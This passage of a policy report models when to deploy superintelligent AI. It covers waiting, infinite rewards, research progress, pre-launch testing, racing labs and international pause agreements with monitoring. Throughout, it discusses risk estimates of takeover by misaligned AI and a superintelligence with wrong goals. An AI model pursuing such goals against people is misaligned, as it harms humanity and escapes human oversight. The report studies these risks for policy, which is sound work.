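Bartha prefers a different assumption, which he calls the Parallax Postulate. Two very distant stars keep the same apparent positions as the Earth moves, even if one is much farther away. Likewise, he suggests, if an outcome already looks infinitely good from an earthly starting point, a person shouldn't risk losing it to get something better. Paradise next year then counts the same as paradise today, so impatience no longer matters. Mortality is the only remaining reason not to wait, and the ceiling is 19 percent. Bartha offers the postulate as prudent advice, not as a requirement of reason. The size of the reward seems a poor basis for choosing between the two answers, since it is infinite in both and they differ only in how impatient people are for it.

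Lehmann reaches a similar result by using a number system that contains infinite numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. His example is a patient who will die within weeks unless a dangerous operation succeeds. Lehmann does not think it irrational to prefer the operation, however slim its chance of success. On his rule, one option beats another only if their values differ by more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger value. An operation with a 51 percent chance of success therefore beats one with a 50 percent chance, but a few more ordinary weeks of life before the operation do not make an option better.

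According to Bartha, Hájek objects that such number systems always contain something larger than the reward, whereas Pascal thought nothing could surpass salvation. This objection matters for interpreting Pascal but much less for a launch, because the case for launching doesn't require the best conceivable outcome.

A third remedy is to let a finite reward grow instead of using an actual infinity, as Bostrom does. But the answer then depends on how value grows with the reward. The limit is 34 percent if every year counts fully, 28 percent with his power function, and zero with logarithmic utility over average lifespans. Somebody who knows only that the reward is infinite can't tell which limit to use. With relative utilities, a person has to supply the missing information by stating what risk they would take to avoid a delay.

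### A small chance of infinity, and other ways to get it

Few people are certain that a successful launch would bring an infinite reward, but Pascal's argument works with any positive probability of one. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, examines what happens when that probability is extremely low, infinitesimal, imprecise or undefined. A low probability makes little difference to the choice of launch date unless delay changes it. If a success has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing an infinite reward whatever the date, that chance multiplies the value of every date equally and cancels out when dates are compared, as the size of the reward does.

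A society that doesn't launch might also reach an infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out that sources of infinite reward needn't be gods, and could even be inanimate pleasure machines. Suppose that while society waits, some safe alternative has a yearly chance λ of delivering the same reward. Waiting one more year then gains λ × C from the alternative and r × p × C from research. It costs (B + λ) × (1 − p) × C, because the planned launch loses value through delay and becomes unnecessary if the alternative arrives first. Setting the gains equal to the cost gives

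p* = B/(B + r + λ).

The alternative lowers the ceiling exactly as faster safety research would. At 1 percent a year, it lowers the ceiling from 34 to 32 percent, and at 5 percent a year, to 26 percent. An infinite reward doesn't weaken this effect, because the alternative offers the same infinite reward.

### A reward that improves while people wait

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, whereas ordinary wine eventually goes bad. Waiting another day is therefore always better, but someone who always waits never drinks the wine.

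The launch model can produce the same trap. A society might use a delay to prepare for sharing the benefits, so that a later success is worth more. If the reward grows at a yearly rate h during the wait, the value of launching in year t is proportional to

e^(ht) × e^(−Bt) × (1 − p) = e^(−(B−h)t) × (1 − p),

and the ceiling becomes (B − h)/(B − h + r). In the standard example, growth of 2 percent a year lowers the ceiling from 34 to 25 percent and lengthens the wait from 3.6 to 6.6 years. Growth of 4 percent gives a ceiling of 12 percent and a wait of 13 years. At 5 percent the wait is 23 years. Once h reaches B, at 5.5 percent, no date is best, because every launch is worse than a slightly later one.

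Jones's running-time model contains such a case, in which utility is logarithmic and each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by a tenth. A safer AI is worth running for longer, and the extra consumption never stops adding value. The value of the best run eventually grows by more than 10 percent with each year of pause, which exceeds a discount rate of 2 percent, so at that rate the pause should never end.

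The reward is unlikely to grow that quickly forever. If it grew by 6 percent a year for 20 years and then stopped, a society that started with a 50 percent risk should launch in year 20. By then the risk would have fallen to 6 percent, far below the ceiling that applies once growth has ended.

Endless waiting is also possible when the prize stays the same. In a puzzle by Edward Gracely, the devil offers a woman in hell one chance to leave, and her odds improve every day she waits. In the version in Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003), the devil tosses one coin if she asks on the first day, two on the second and so on, and a single head sets her free. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) explains that she never seems to have reason to ask, because another day in hell adds only finite torment, while even a tiny improvement in her odds of infinite joy is worth an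 infinite amount. But if she follows this reasoning every day, she never leaves.

In the launch model, her B is zero because she can't die, the offer never expires, and finite torment doesn't matter compared with the prize. The ceiling B/(B + r) is therefore also zero. Her risk halves every day but never reaches zero, so there is no day on which she should ask. A very small B is enough to change this. If the devil had a one-in-a-million chance each day of withdrawing the offer, she should ask on the 19th day, because waiting for the 20th would improve her odds by slightly less than one in a million.

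People who face ordinary mortality will not fall into this trap, however large the reward. The impersonal view comes closer to it, because B may then be only a small yearly risk of extinction. A society that had removed nearly every other danger and did not discount the future could have reason to wait a very long time. It would do better to commit in advance to launching once the risk falls to some low level than to decide again each year, since launching at almost any such level is better than never launching.

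### When failure is worse than death

The basic model gives a failed launch a value of zero. A failure could be worse than that if it left people alive in lasting misery. Suppose that failure is k times as bad as success is good, and that both are very large compared with ordinary life. The value of launching in year t is then

C × e^(−Bt) × [(1 − p) − k × p] = C × e^(−Bt) × [1 − (1 + k) × p].

This is the earlier expression with (1 + k) × p in place of p, so the ceiling is divided by 1 + k. If failure is as bad as success is good (k = 1), the ceiling in the standard example falls from 34 to 17 percent, and the best wait starting from a 50 percent risk rises from 3.6 to 10 years. If failure is nine times as bad (k = 9), the ceiling is 3.4 percent and the wait is 25 years. In a now-or-never choice with an unlimited reward, harm on this scale also lowers the highest acceptable risk from 100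 percent to 1/(1 + k).

Bostrom makes the opposite adjustment. He notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and that the tolerable chance of building one could therefore be as high as 100 percent. In the formula, k is negative when a failure still leaves people with part of the reward. If they kept half of it, the ceiling would double to 69 percent. If they kept two thirds, society should launch at once whatever the risk.

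When the possible harm and the possible reward are both literally infinite, expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bartha addresses this problem in a version of Pascal's wager where unbelievers face eternal punishment. He measures every outcome against damnation. Under the Parallax Postulate, paradise and an ordinary life then count the same, since both are infinitely better than damnation. Without the postulate, paradise can still be infinitely better than an ordinary life, and an ordinary life counts for no more than damnation does.

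The two assumptions lead to the same choice in Pascal's bet but to opposite choices for a launch. If paradise and ordinary life count the same, society should never launch while there is any chance of an infinitely bad failure. If ordinary life and damnation count the same, the harm drops out of the calculation and the original ceiling applies again. Most people would probably reject both extremes. Someone who is indifferent between an ordinary life and an even chance of paradise or damnation has a k of 1 and a ceiling of 17 percent. Someone who would want a 90 percent chance of paradise before taking that gamble has a k of 9 and shouldn't launch until the risk falls to 3.4 percent.

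## What if nobody knows how fast waiting reduces the risk?

Applying the ceiling B/(B + r) requires knowing how dangerous a launch would be today and how fast waiting makes it safer. Statisticians publish death rates every year, but nobody has measured either of these.

### How dangerous would a launch be today?

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from a few percent to near certainty. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Gan cites two higher figures. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project used 75 percent in a worked example of development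 at full speed. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain.

These people are not all estimating the same thing. A takeover might not kill everyone. In the model, p₀ is the chance that a launch on a given date goes wrong, which is different from a forecast for the whole century.

With an unlimited reward, waiting is better than launching now if r × p is greater than B × (1 − p). Rearranging this earlier launch condition gives the rate of progress above which waiting is better, r = B × (1 − p)/p, for each estimate of today's risk. The table shows that rate as a yearly fall in risk, calculated for this report. The last column uses today's actual death rate and assumes no impatience.

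| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall needed, B = 5.5% | Yearly fall needed, B = 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 13% |
| 10% | 39% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Someone who believes the 75 percent figure can justify waiting if research makes almost any progress, but at 5 percent, research has to remove about two thirds of the danger every year. That requirement no longer holds if they drop the 3 percent time preference and use today's death rate.

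### What evidence is there about the speed of progress?

There is very little evidence on how fast waiting reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project judges that a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it, would cut the risk from its estimate of 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause, which he describes as a modelling assumption. On that assumption, one year removes 47 percent of the risk. If the risk kept falling at that rate, the ceiling on risk at launch would be 8 percent, and a society starting at 75 percent should wait about three and a half years.

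McAleese, by contrast, guessed that a year of research takes one percentage point off a 50 percent risk. That is a relative fall of 2 percent a year, which gives a ceiling of 73 percent and no reason to wait. Neither this rate nor the earlier one was measured, and the range between them is wide enough to justify almost any policy.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but thinks it doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

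### If some of the risk never goes away

Research may also be unable to remove all the danger. In Jones's baseline, half of the risk remains however much society spends on reducing it.

Suppose that the risk can't fall below a floor f, and that each year's research removes a fixed share of whatever lies above the floor. The risk in year t is then f + (p₀ − f)e^(−rt), so it falls by r × (p − f) a year instead of r × p. With an unlimited reward, the time to launch comes when this gain equals the loss from delay:

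r × (p − f) = B × (1 − p), which gives p = (B + r × f)/(B + r).

This formula is also derived here. In the standard example, with B at 5.5 percent and a 10 percent yearly fall, a floor of 20 percent raises the highest acceptable risk from 34 to 47 percent, because research has less risk to remove. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait falls from 3.6 years to ten months.

A society with an unlimited reward should always launch eventually, because the ceiling on acceptable risk is always above the floor that research can reach. Even if research could never bring the risk below 90 percent, the society should launch once the risk fell to 93 percent. With a finite reward, launching is worthwhile only if the floor is below the now-or-never cutoff. If success would make life twice as good, that cutoff is 72 percent, so a society facing a floor of 75 percent should never launch.

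### When is news worth a delay?

People who don't know r may find out by waiting. Suppose that a launch today has a 50 percent risk, and that research is equally likely to reduce it by 10 percent a year or not at all. The reward is unlimited and B is 5.5 percent.

If nobody will ever learn which case holds, launching now is the best choice and is worth 50 percent of the reward. The average risk in year t is 25 percent plus 25 percent × e^(−rt), the same as if the risk had a floor of 25 percent. With that floor, the ceiling is 50.7 percent, just above today's risk of 50 percent.

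Now suppose that one year of research would reveal the answer:

- If research works, society keeps waiting until year 3.6 and launches at a 34 percent risk. Seen from today, that is worth 54.0 percent of the reward.
- If research doesn't work, society launches at the end of the first year at the same 50 percent risk. The delay has reduced the value to 47.3 percent.

The average is 50.6 percent, so waiting for the news is slightly better than launching now. The news is worth waiting for only if it arrives within 18 months. If it takes a year, waiting is worthwhile only if research has at least a 40 percent chance of working. Without any news, that chance would have to exceed 52 percent.

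Economists who study irreversible investments call this gain the option value of waiting. A factory might cost $100 million and turn out to be worth either $150 million or $70 million, with equal chances. Building now has an expected profit of $10 million. If the firm waits a year to learn the factory's value, it builds only in the good case, for an expected profit of $25 million, or about $23 million after discounting at 10 percent. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if it would be profitable today.

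The firm responds to bad news by not building, but in the launch example, bad news about research is a reason to launch at once, because waiting longer would not reduce the risk. The difference is due to the unlimited reward. If the reward were modest and the risk high, the same news could be a reason never to launch.

A year of waiting also probably wouldn't settle the question. In the good case, the risk falls from 50 to 45 percent in that time. Telling those two failure rates apart takes about 400 independent trials, and nobody can run even one trial of a launch that might kill everyone.

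### Learning from time or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that adopts a new technology sector by sector while learning whether it is harmful. A disaster may reveal harmful uses at an unknown date, and some sectors that have adopted the technology by then will be unable to stop using it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. For example, suppose people initially believe there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it would strike at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, they would put the chance at about 8 percent.

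Adoption should therefore be gradual. Under fairly weak conditions, it should start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. When potential damage is large, a technology that grows faster should eventually spread more slowly. As its growth rate approaches the discount rate, its discounted benefits approach infinity, and the best level of adoption falls to zero.

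An unlimited benefit thus stops adoption in this model, whereas in Bostrom's basic model it raises the acceptable risk to the ceiling. The results differ because Acemoglu and Lensman let the technology keep improving whether or not anyone uses it. When it improves almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses almost nothing, and the damage from a disaster has become enormous. In the launch formula, this corresponds to a reward that grows almost fast enough during the wait to offset discounting, so both the loss from waiting and the ceiling are close to zero. Their model has no deaths from old age or disease. With a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, the ceiling would stay at 19 percent even if growth in the reward completely offset discounting.

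Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning." He also models the case where harms show up only through real use. That model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first is proportional to how widely society adopts the technology.

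Suppose that using the technology everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 per period, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can use the first period as an experiment and then withdraw the technology if it proves harmful, it should adopt it everywhere at once at any chance of harm up to 39 percent.

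If adoption can't be undone, there is again a reason for caution. At a 20 percent chance of harm, full adoption is best if society can reverse it. If it can't, the best first step in Gans's expected-value calculation is about 69 percent adoption, which gives society a good chance of discovering the harm while limiting the damage.

A launch that might kill everyone is the extreme case of an irreversible decision, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. But Gans's argument still applies to the weaker systems that come earlier. If researchers learn mostly from systems in use, banning their use would also slow safety progress. Pausing development while leaving those systems in use would do less harm to research.

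### A short pause with the finished system

Bostrom expects the speed of safety research to depend on when the pause occurs. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. Once the system exists, they can study it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. This would produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress would then slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

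The schedule in the earlier medical breakthrough example has this shape. The last column below gives the ceiling formula's result for each of the four stages, with B at 5.5 percent and an unlimited reward.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 4% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 16% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 52% |
| Fourth | no end | 2% | 73% |

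A risk of 50 percent falls to 35 percent by the end of the first stage and 26 percent by the end of the second. It stays above the ceiling throughout both stages, so waiting is worthwhile. The ceiling jumps to 52 percent when the third stage begins, so society should launch then, after a pause of 1.3 years.

For the more modest reward in that earlier example, Bostrom calculates a pause of 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. With an unlimited reward and every year counting fully, the pause from 80 percent is only 1.3 years, and society launches at a 42 percent risk. The unlimited reward cuts the last five years of the pause because progress in those years is so slow.

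Bostrom also considers what happens if society can speed up the work before the pause. Suppose that the system would normally be ready in five years and that the risk falls 5 percent a year until then. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, it is best to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before the system would normally have been ready. If it starts at 80 percent, it is best to launch 2.2 years after the system would normally have been ready. Bostrom's summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that society should build the system quickly and then take its time before launching it.

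The advice depends on the windfall, for which Bostrom offers an argument but no data. It also depends on the finished system being harmless while researchers study it. Gan drops this assumption because he counts the danger from systems already running. He models an 18-month period that begins with AI that can automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In his model, three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months.

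In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. By month 17, another month of pause would add more danger than it removed, because the model already running is very dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best starting date does not change. A much later pause becomes best only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful for later models. The best start is then in month 9, and the pause cuts the probability by 48 percentage points instead of 45. However, Gan's main scenario counts no danger after the 18 months, whereas Bostrom's launch risk all comes after the system is finished. A late pause is worth more if most of the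 danger comes from the final deployment.

### Testing before launch

Safety research can make a system safer and show how safe it already is. Bostrom separates these two effects in a model where nobody knows how risky the system is when it is first ready. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Research then reduces the risk in the same stages as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. If the risk is 30 percent when the system is tested, it has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

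In the schedule above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. These tests usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they are better at identifying clearly terrible systems.

Bostrom computes the best policy numerically by working backwards from a final date. Under this policy, the decision to launch depends on the tests so far, so the launch date isn't fixed in advance. On average, society launches after 1.4 years if the system started with a 1 percent risk and after 8.9 years if it started with a 99 percent risk.

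He compares this policy with the best fixed pause for someone with the same initial uncertainty but no tests. Under this schedule, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year in the third stage instead of 5 percent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because society doesn't have to wait as long to launch systems that pass.

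The tests raise expected utility by at most 3.6 percent in Bostrom's eight scenarios. He attributes the small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also help researchers work on the right problems. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act when one fails.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

A regulator may have to set the rules before learning how well safety research works. Gan asks when a regulator in that position can guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development. In his scenario, the cap is 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

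Without any safety research, the final model's hazard from operation alone would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. That takes about 17.2 months if all computing power is devoted to safety and research is as productive as the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. Development can last at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus 12 of delay. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no rule can keep both the hazard under the cap and the delay within 12 months if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value.

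That calculation leaves no computing power for building anything. Gan therefore also proposes a practical rule called "learn-then-replay". The company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then develops the technology at the normal pace, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

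Both promises hold under this rule as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed with fully productive research. If research is as productive as the fitted value, the risk under the rule is 2 percent. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, Gan leaves open whether any rule can work.

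To get this safety, customers go without AI services until development ends in month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could use a milder version with 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent, and an 8 percent risk would remain. Evidence about productivity is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve the research itself.

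If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. In that case, requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety that lengthen development by a year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend more time with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster.

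Gan compares rules that fix the dates of development with rules that cap the risk. If research is less productive than expected, fixed dates lead to a higher risk, while a cap leads to a longer delay. In his scenario, meeting the cap takes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter.

The launch model involves a similar choice. Suppose that the reward is unlimited and the risk starts at 50 percent. A society expects the risk to fall by 10 percent a year, but it actually falls by 1 percent a year.

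- If the society has committed to launch when the risk reaches 34 percent, it waits 37.5 years and gets 8 percent of the reward in expectation.
- If it has committed to launch after 3.6 years, it gets 42 percent.
- If it had launched at once, it would have got 50 percent.

The ceiling is therefore a poor permanent limit when r is uncertain. People who learn that research is slower than expected should recalculate the ceiling, which in this case rises to 85 percent. Many would find that hard to accept, as they would have to tolerate more danger because the danger has proved hard to reduce.

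### Spending money instead of time

Society can also try to speed up research. Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on reducing the risk beforehand. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3 percent.

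In his baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and research could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output on research would remove half of the removable risk. Counting only the interests of people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a year's output removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share would fall to 7.2 percent.

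Jones then draws the uncertain quantities at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent of output, and it is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the draws. In a third of them, spending nothing is best, generally because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of output, and spending nothing is best in only 13 percent of the draws.

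Faster research is valuable in the launch model too. In the standard example with an unlimited reward, doubling the yearly fall in risk from 10 to 20 percent raises the value of the best plan from 54 to 64 percent of the reward.

The amount worth spending on research depends heavily on the size of the reward, unlike the choice of launch date, because a larger reward doesn't raise the value of the consumption people give up to pay for the research. When Jones triples the value of surviving, by including one future generation as large as the present population, the best share of output to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. If the value of survival grew without limit, his formula would push that share towards 100 percent. Half of the original risk would still remain, because he assumes that no amount of spending can remove it.

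## What changes when a rival can launch first?

The ceiling of B/(B + r) assumes that a society can put off its launch for as long as it likes. A company or government with competitors can't rely on that, because someone else may launch while it waits.

Bostrom's formula doesn't include a rival, and the extension below is derived in this report. Suppose that a rival launches at a yearly rate λ and succeeds with probability s. At a rate of 0.3, the rival has a 26 percent chance of launching within a year. Suppose also that the reward is unlimited and that people don't mind who provides it, so a rival's success is worth as much to them as their own.

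Waiting another year gains r × p × C from research and λ × s × C from the chance that the rival launches successfully. It costs (B + λ) × (1 − p) × C, because delay erodes the reward and because any launch by the rival, successful or not, removes the chance to launch later. Setting the gains equal to the cost gives

p* = [B + λ(1 − s)]/(B + λ + r).

The table applies this to the standard example, starting from a 50 percent risk. The waits apply only if the rival hasn't launched in the meantime.

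| Rival | Risk ceiling | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 3.6 years |
| Careless (s = 0.5, λ = 0.3) | 45% | 1.1 years |
| Careful (s = 0.9, λ = 0.3) | 18% | 9.5 years |

The new ceiling is a weighted average of the old one and the rival's risk, 1 − s. The faster the rival, the more its risk counts. When the rival is about to launch, the best policy is to launch first if one's own system is safer. If the rival's risk always equals one's own, λ drops out of the formula and the ceiling stays at 34 percent. People who don't mind who wins therefore have no reason to hurry unless they think the rival would take a bigger risk than they would.

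### When only one's own victory counts

If a company or government sees no value in a rival's success, losing the race is as bad for it as dying before the launch. λ therefore adds to the loss from waiting, and the ceiling becomes (B + λ)/(B + λ + r), which is 77 percent in the example, however careful the rival is.

Sharing the reward would lower this ceiling. If the careful rival is still in the race and the loser gets a quarter of the reward, the ceiling falls from 77 to 58 percent. With an equal split it falls to 18 percent, the same as for people who don't mind who wins.

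The size of the reward cancels out of all these formulas as long as λ stays fixed. But a bigger reward gives rivals a reason to spend more and move faster, which raises λ. When λ is 1 a year, the ceiling for an actor who counts only its own victory is 91 percent, and when λ is 3 a year, it is 97 percent. An unlimited reward can therefore recreate something close to the now-or-never choice.

Governments may also accept more risk than humanity should, because a government is easier to destroy than a species. Binder pointed out that this can make sharing safety methods dangerous. Suppose a government believes it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and launch risk falls by a tenth each year. The government would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7 percent, while humanity should accept at most 0.9 percent. If someone published a technique that cut the launch risk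 from 20 to 8 percent, this government would launch immediately, about 20 years too early for humanity.

But sharing the technique doesn't always raise total risk. Without it, the same government would have launched about eight years later with a risk of 8.7 percent, which is slightly worse. Sharing does harm if the government would otherwise not have launched, or if a more careful developer would have launched first.

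### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two identical players who are racing to deploy advanced AI. The winner takes a prize V and pays an investment cost I. If the launch fails, each player suffers a loss D, whoever launched. When the loser gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are:

- (1 − p) × V − p × D − I for the player who launches first
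- −p × D for the player who comes second

Launching first, rather than letting the rival do so, changes a player's expected payoff by (1 − p) × V − I, which doesn't contain D, the damage from a catastrophe. Each player therefore wants to go first whenever the expected prize, (1 − p) × V, exceeds the investment, I, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be.

If the investment costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 100 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the players race for any prize above 1.1. But a launch has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize is above 12.2, and for the two players together only if it is above 23.3. Between 1.1 and 12.2, players launch at an expected loss to themselves, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost ten times as much, the region would extend to 112.

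In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire can avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe because Tan assumes the rival will launch anyway, at the same risk. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers the decision before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing.

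With an unlimited prize, the players are outside the suicide region because the prize exceeds any finite threshold. Even Tan's social planner would then launch at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because the planner's only alternative is a payoff of zero. A race is still wasteful because it removes the option to wait. In the standard example, where the risk starts at 80 percent, a forced launch today is worth 20 percent of the reward, compared with 42 percent for a society that can wait eight years.

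Concern about safety can make the race worse. In the numerical example, suppose a player thinks its own launch has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's has 15 percent. Going first saves this player an expected loss of 5, which is more than the investment costs, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. A worse catastrophe would make it more eager to launch. Each player can believe the other is riskier, though they can't both be right. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

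Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To match the planner's threshold, the penalty would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The other is to share the prize, and with the figures above, the loser would need to receive about 48 percent. Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to adopt measures like these.

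### How the prize affects speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It covers the same dangerous period as Gan's work on regulation. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, and arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

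| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the first row maximises the labs' joint payoff. Under this rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent, which is one month's discounting. This is Binder's rule again, and the size of the prize does not matter because some lab wins it at any pace. A racing lab accepts the delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3 percent, because it counts just a third of the danger that its own research creates and slowing down would reduce its chance of winning.

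The labs in Gan's model discount the future by 3 percent a year but ignore deaths from age and disease. Adding Bostrom's 2.5 percent annual mortality would raise the common rule's monthly requirement to about 0.46 percent. The best length in the model would then be between 55 and 69 months, still far longer than in the race.

The prize matters when labs compete for it. In the baseline, half of the labs' combined value goes to the winner, and they keep the rest whoever wins. If only a quarter goes to the winner, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 49 percent. If three quarters goes to the winner, the chance rises to 81 percent. By then the labs are using all the computing power they can for research, so a larger prize couldn't make them go faster. If the prize and the value that labs keep regardless both grew a thousandfold, nothing would change, because the race depends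 on the winner's share of the total value, not on its size.

These figures don't show that prizes are what makes real labs hurry, because Gan assumes that labs race at a certain speed and then works out how strong the competition must be to explain it. Competition for the prize also accounts for more of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when racing is more dangerous. Its share, averaged over two ways of calculating it, is 65 percent when racing carries a 75 percent risk and 44 percent when racing carries a 25 percent risk.

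If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still be 54 percent if the labs raced, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same computing power devoted to safety.

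Labs would also slow to the common pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs would probably delay publication or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

### What could make waiting possible

A country that pauses alone has some time before a rival overtakes it. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent.

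A badly chosen rule can raise the global risk. If the leader adopts a cap on monthly hazard, like the one Gan considers for a single regulator, the risk from its own systems alone falls. But the cap slows the leader down just as AI becomes most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up despite having done much less safety research. The global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

Much of the benefit of waiting depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7 percent. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

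Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If a country that gets caught falls back into an open race, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, though about two thirds of any attempts would still succeed. Monitoring also has to reduce each country's payoff by less than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race.

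Each country has to detect a secret programme early enough to respond, and this gets harder as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up faster each month, even if the visible gap hasn't changed. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to 25.5. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

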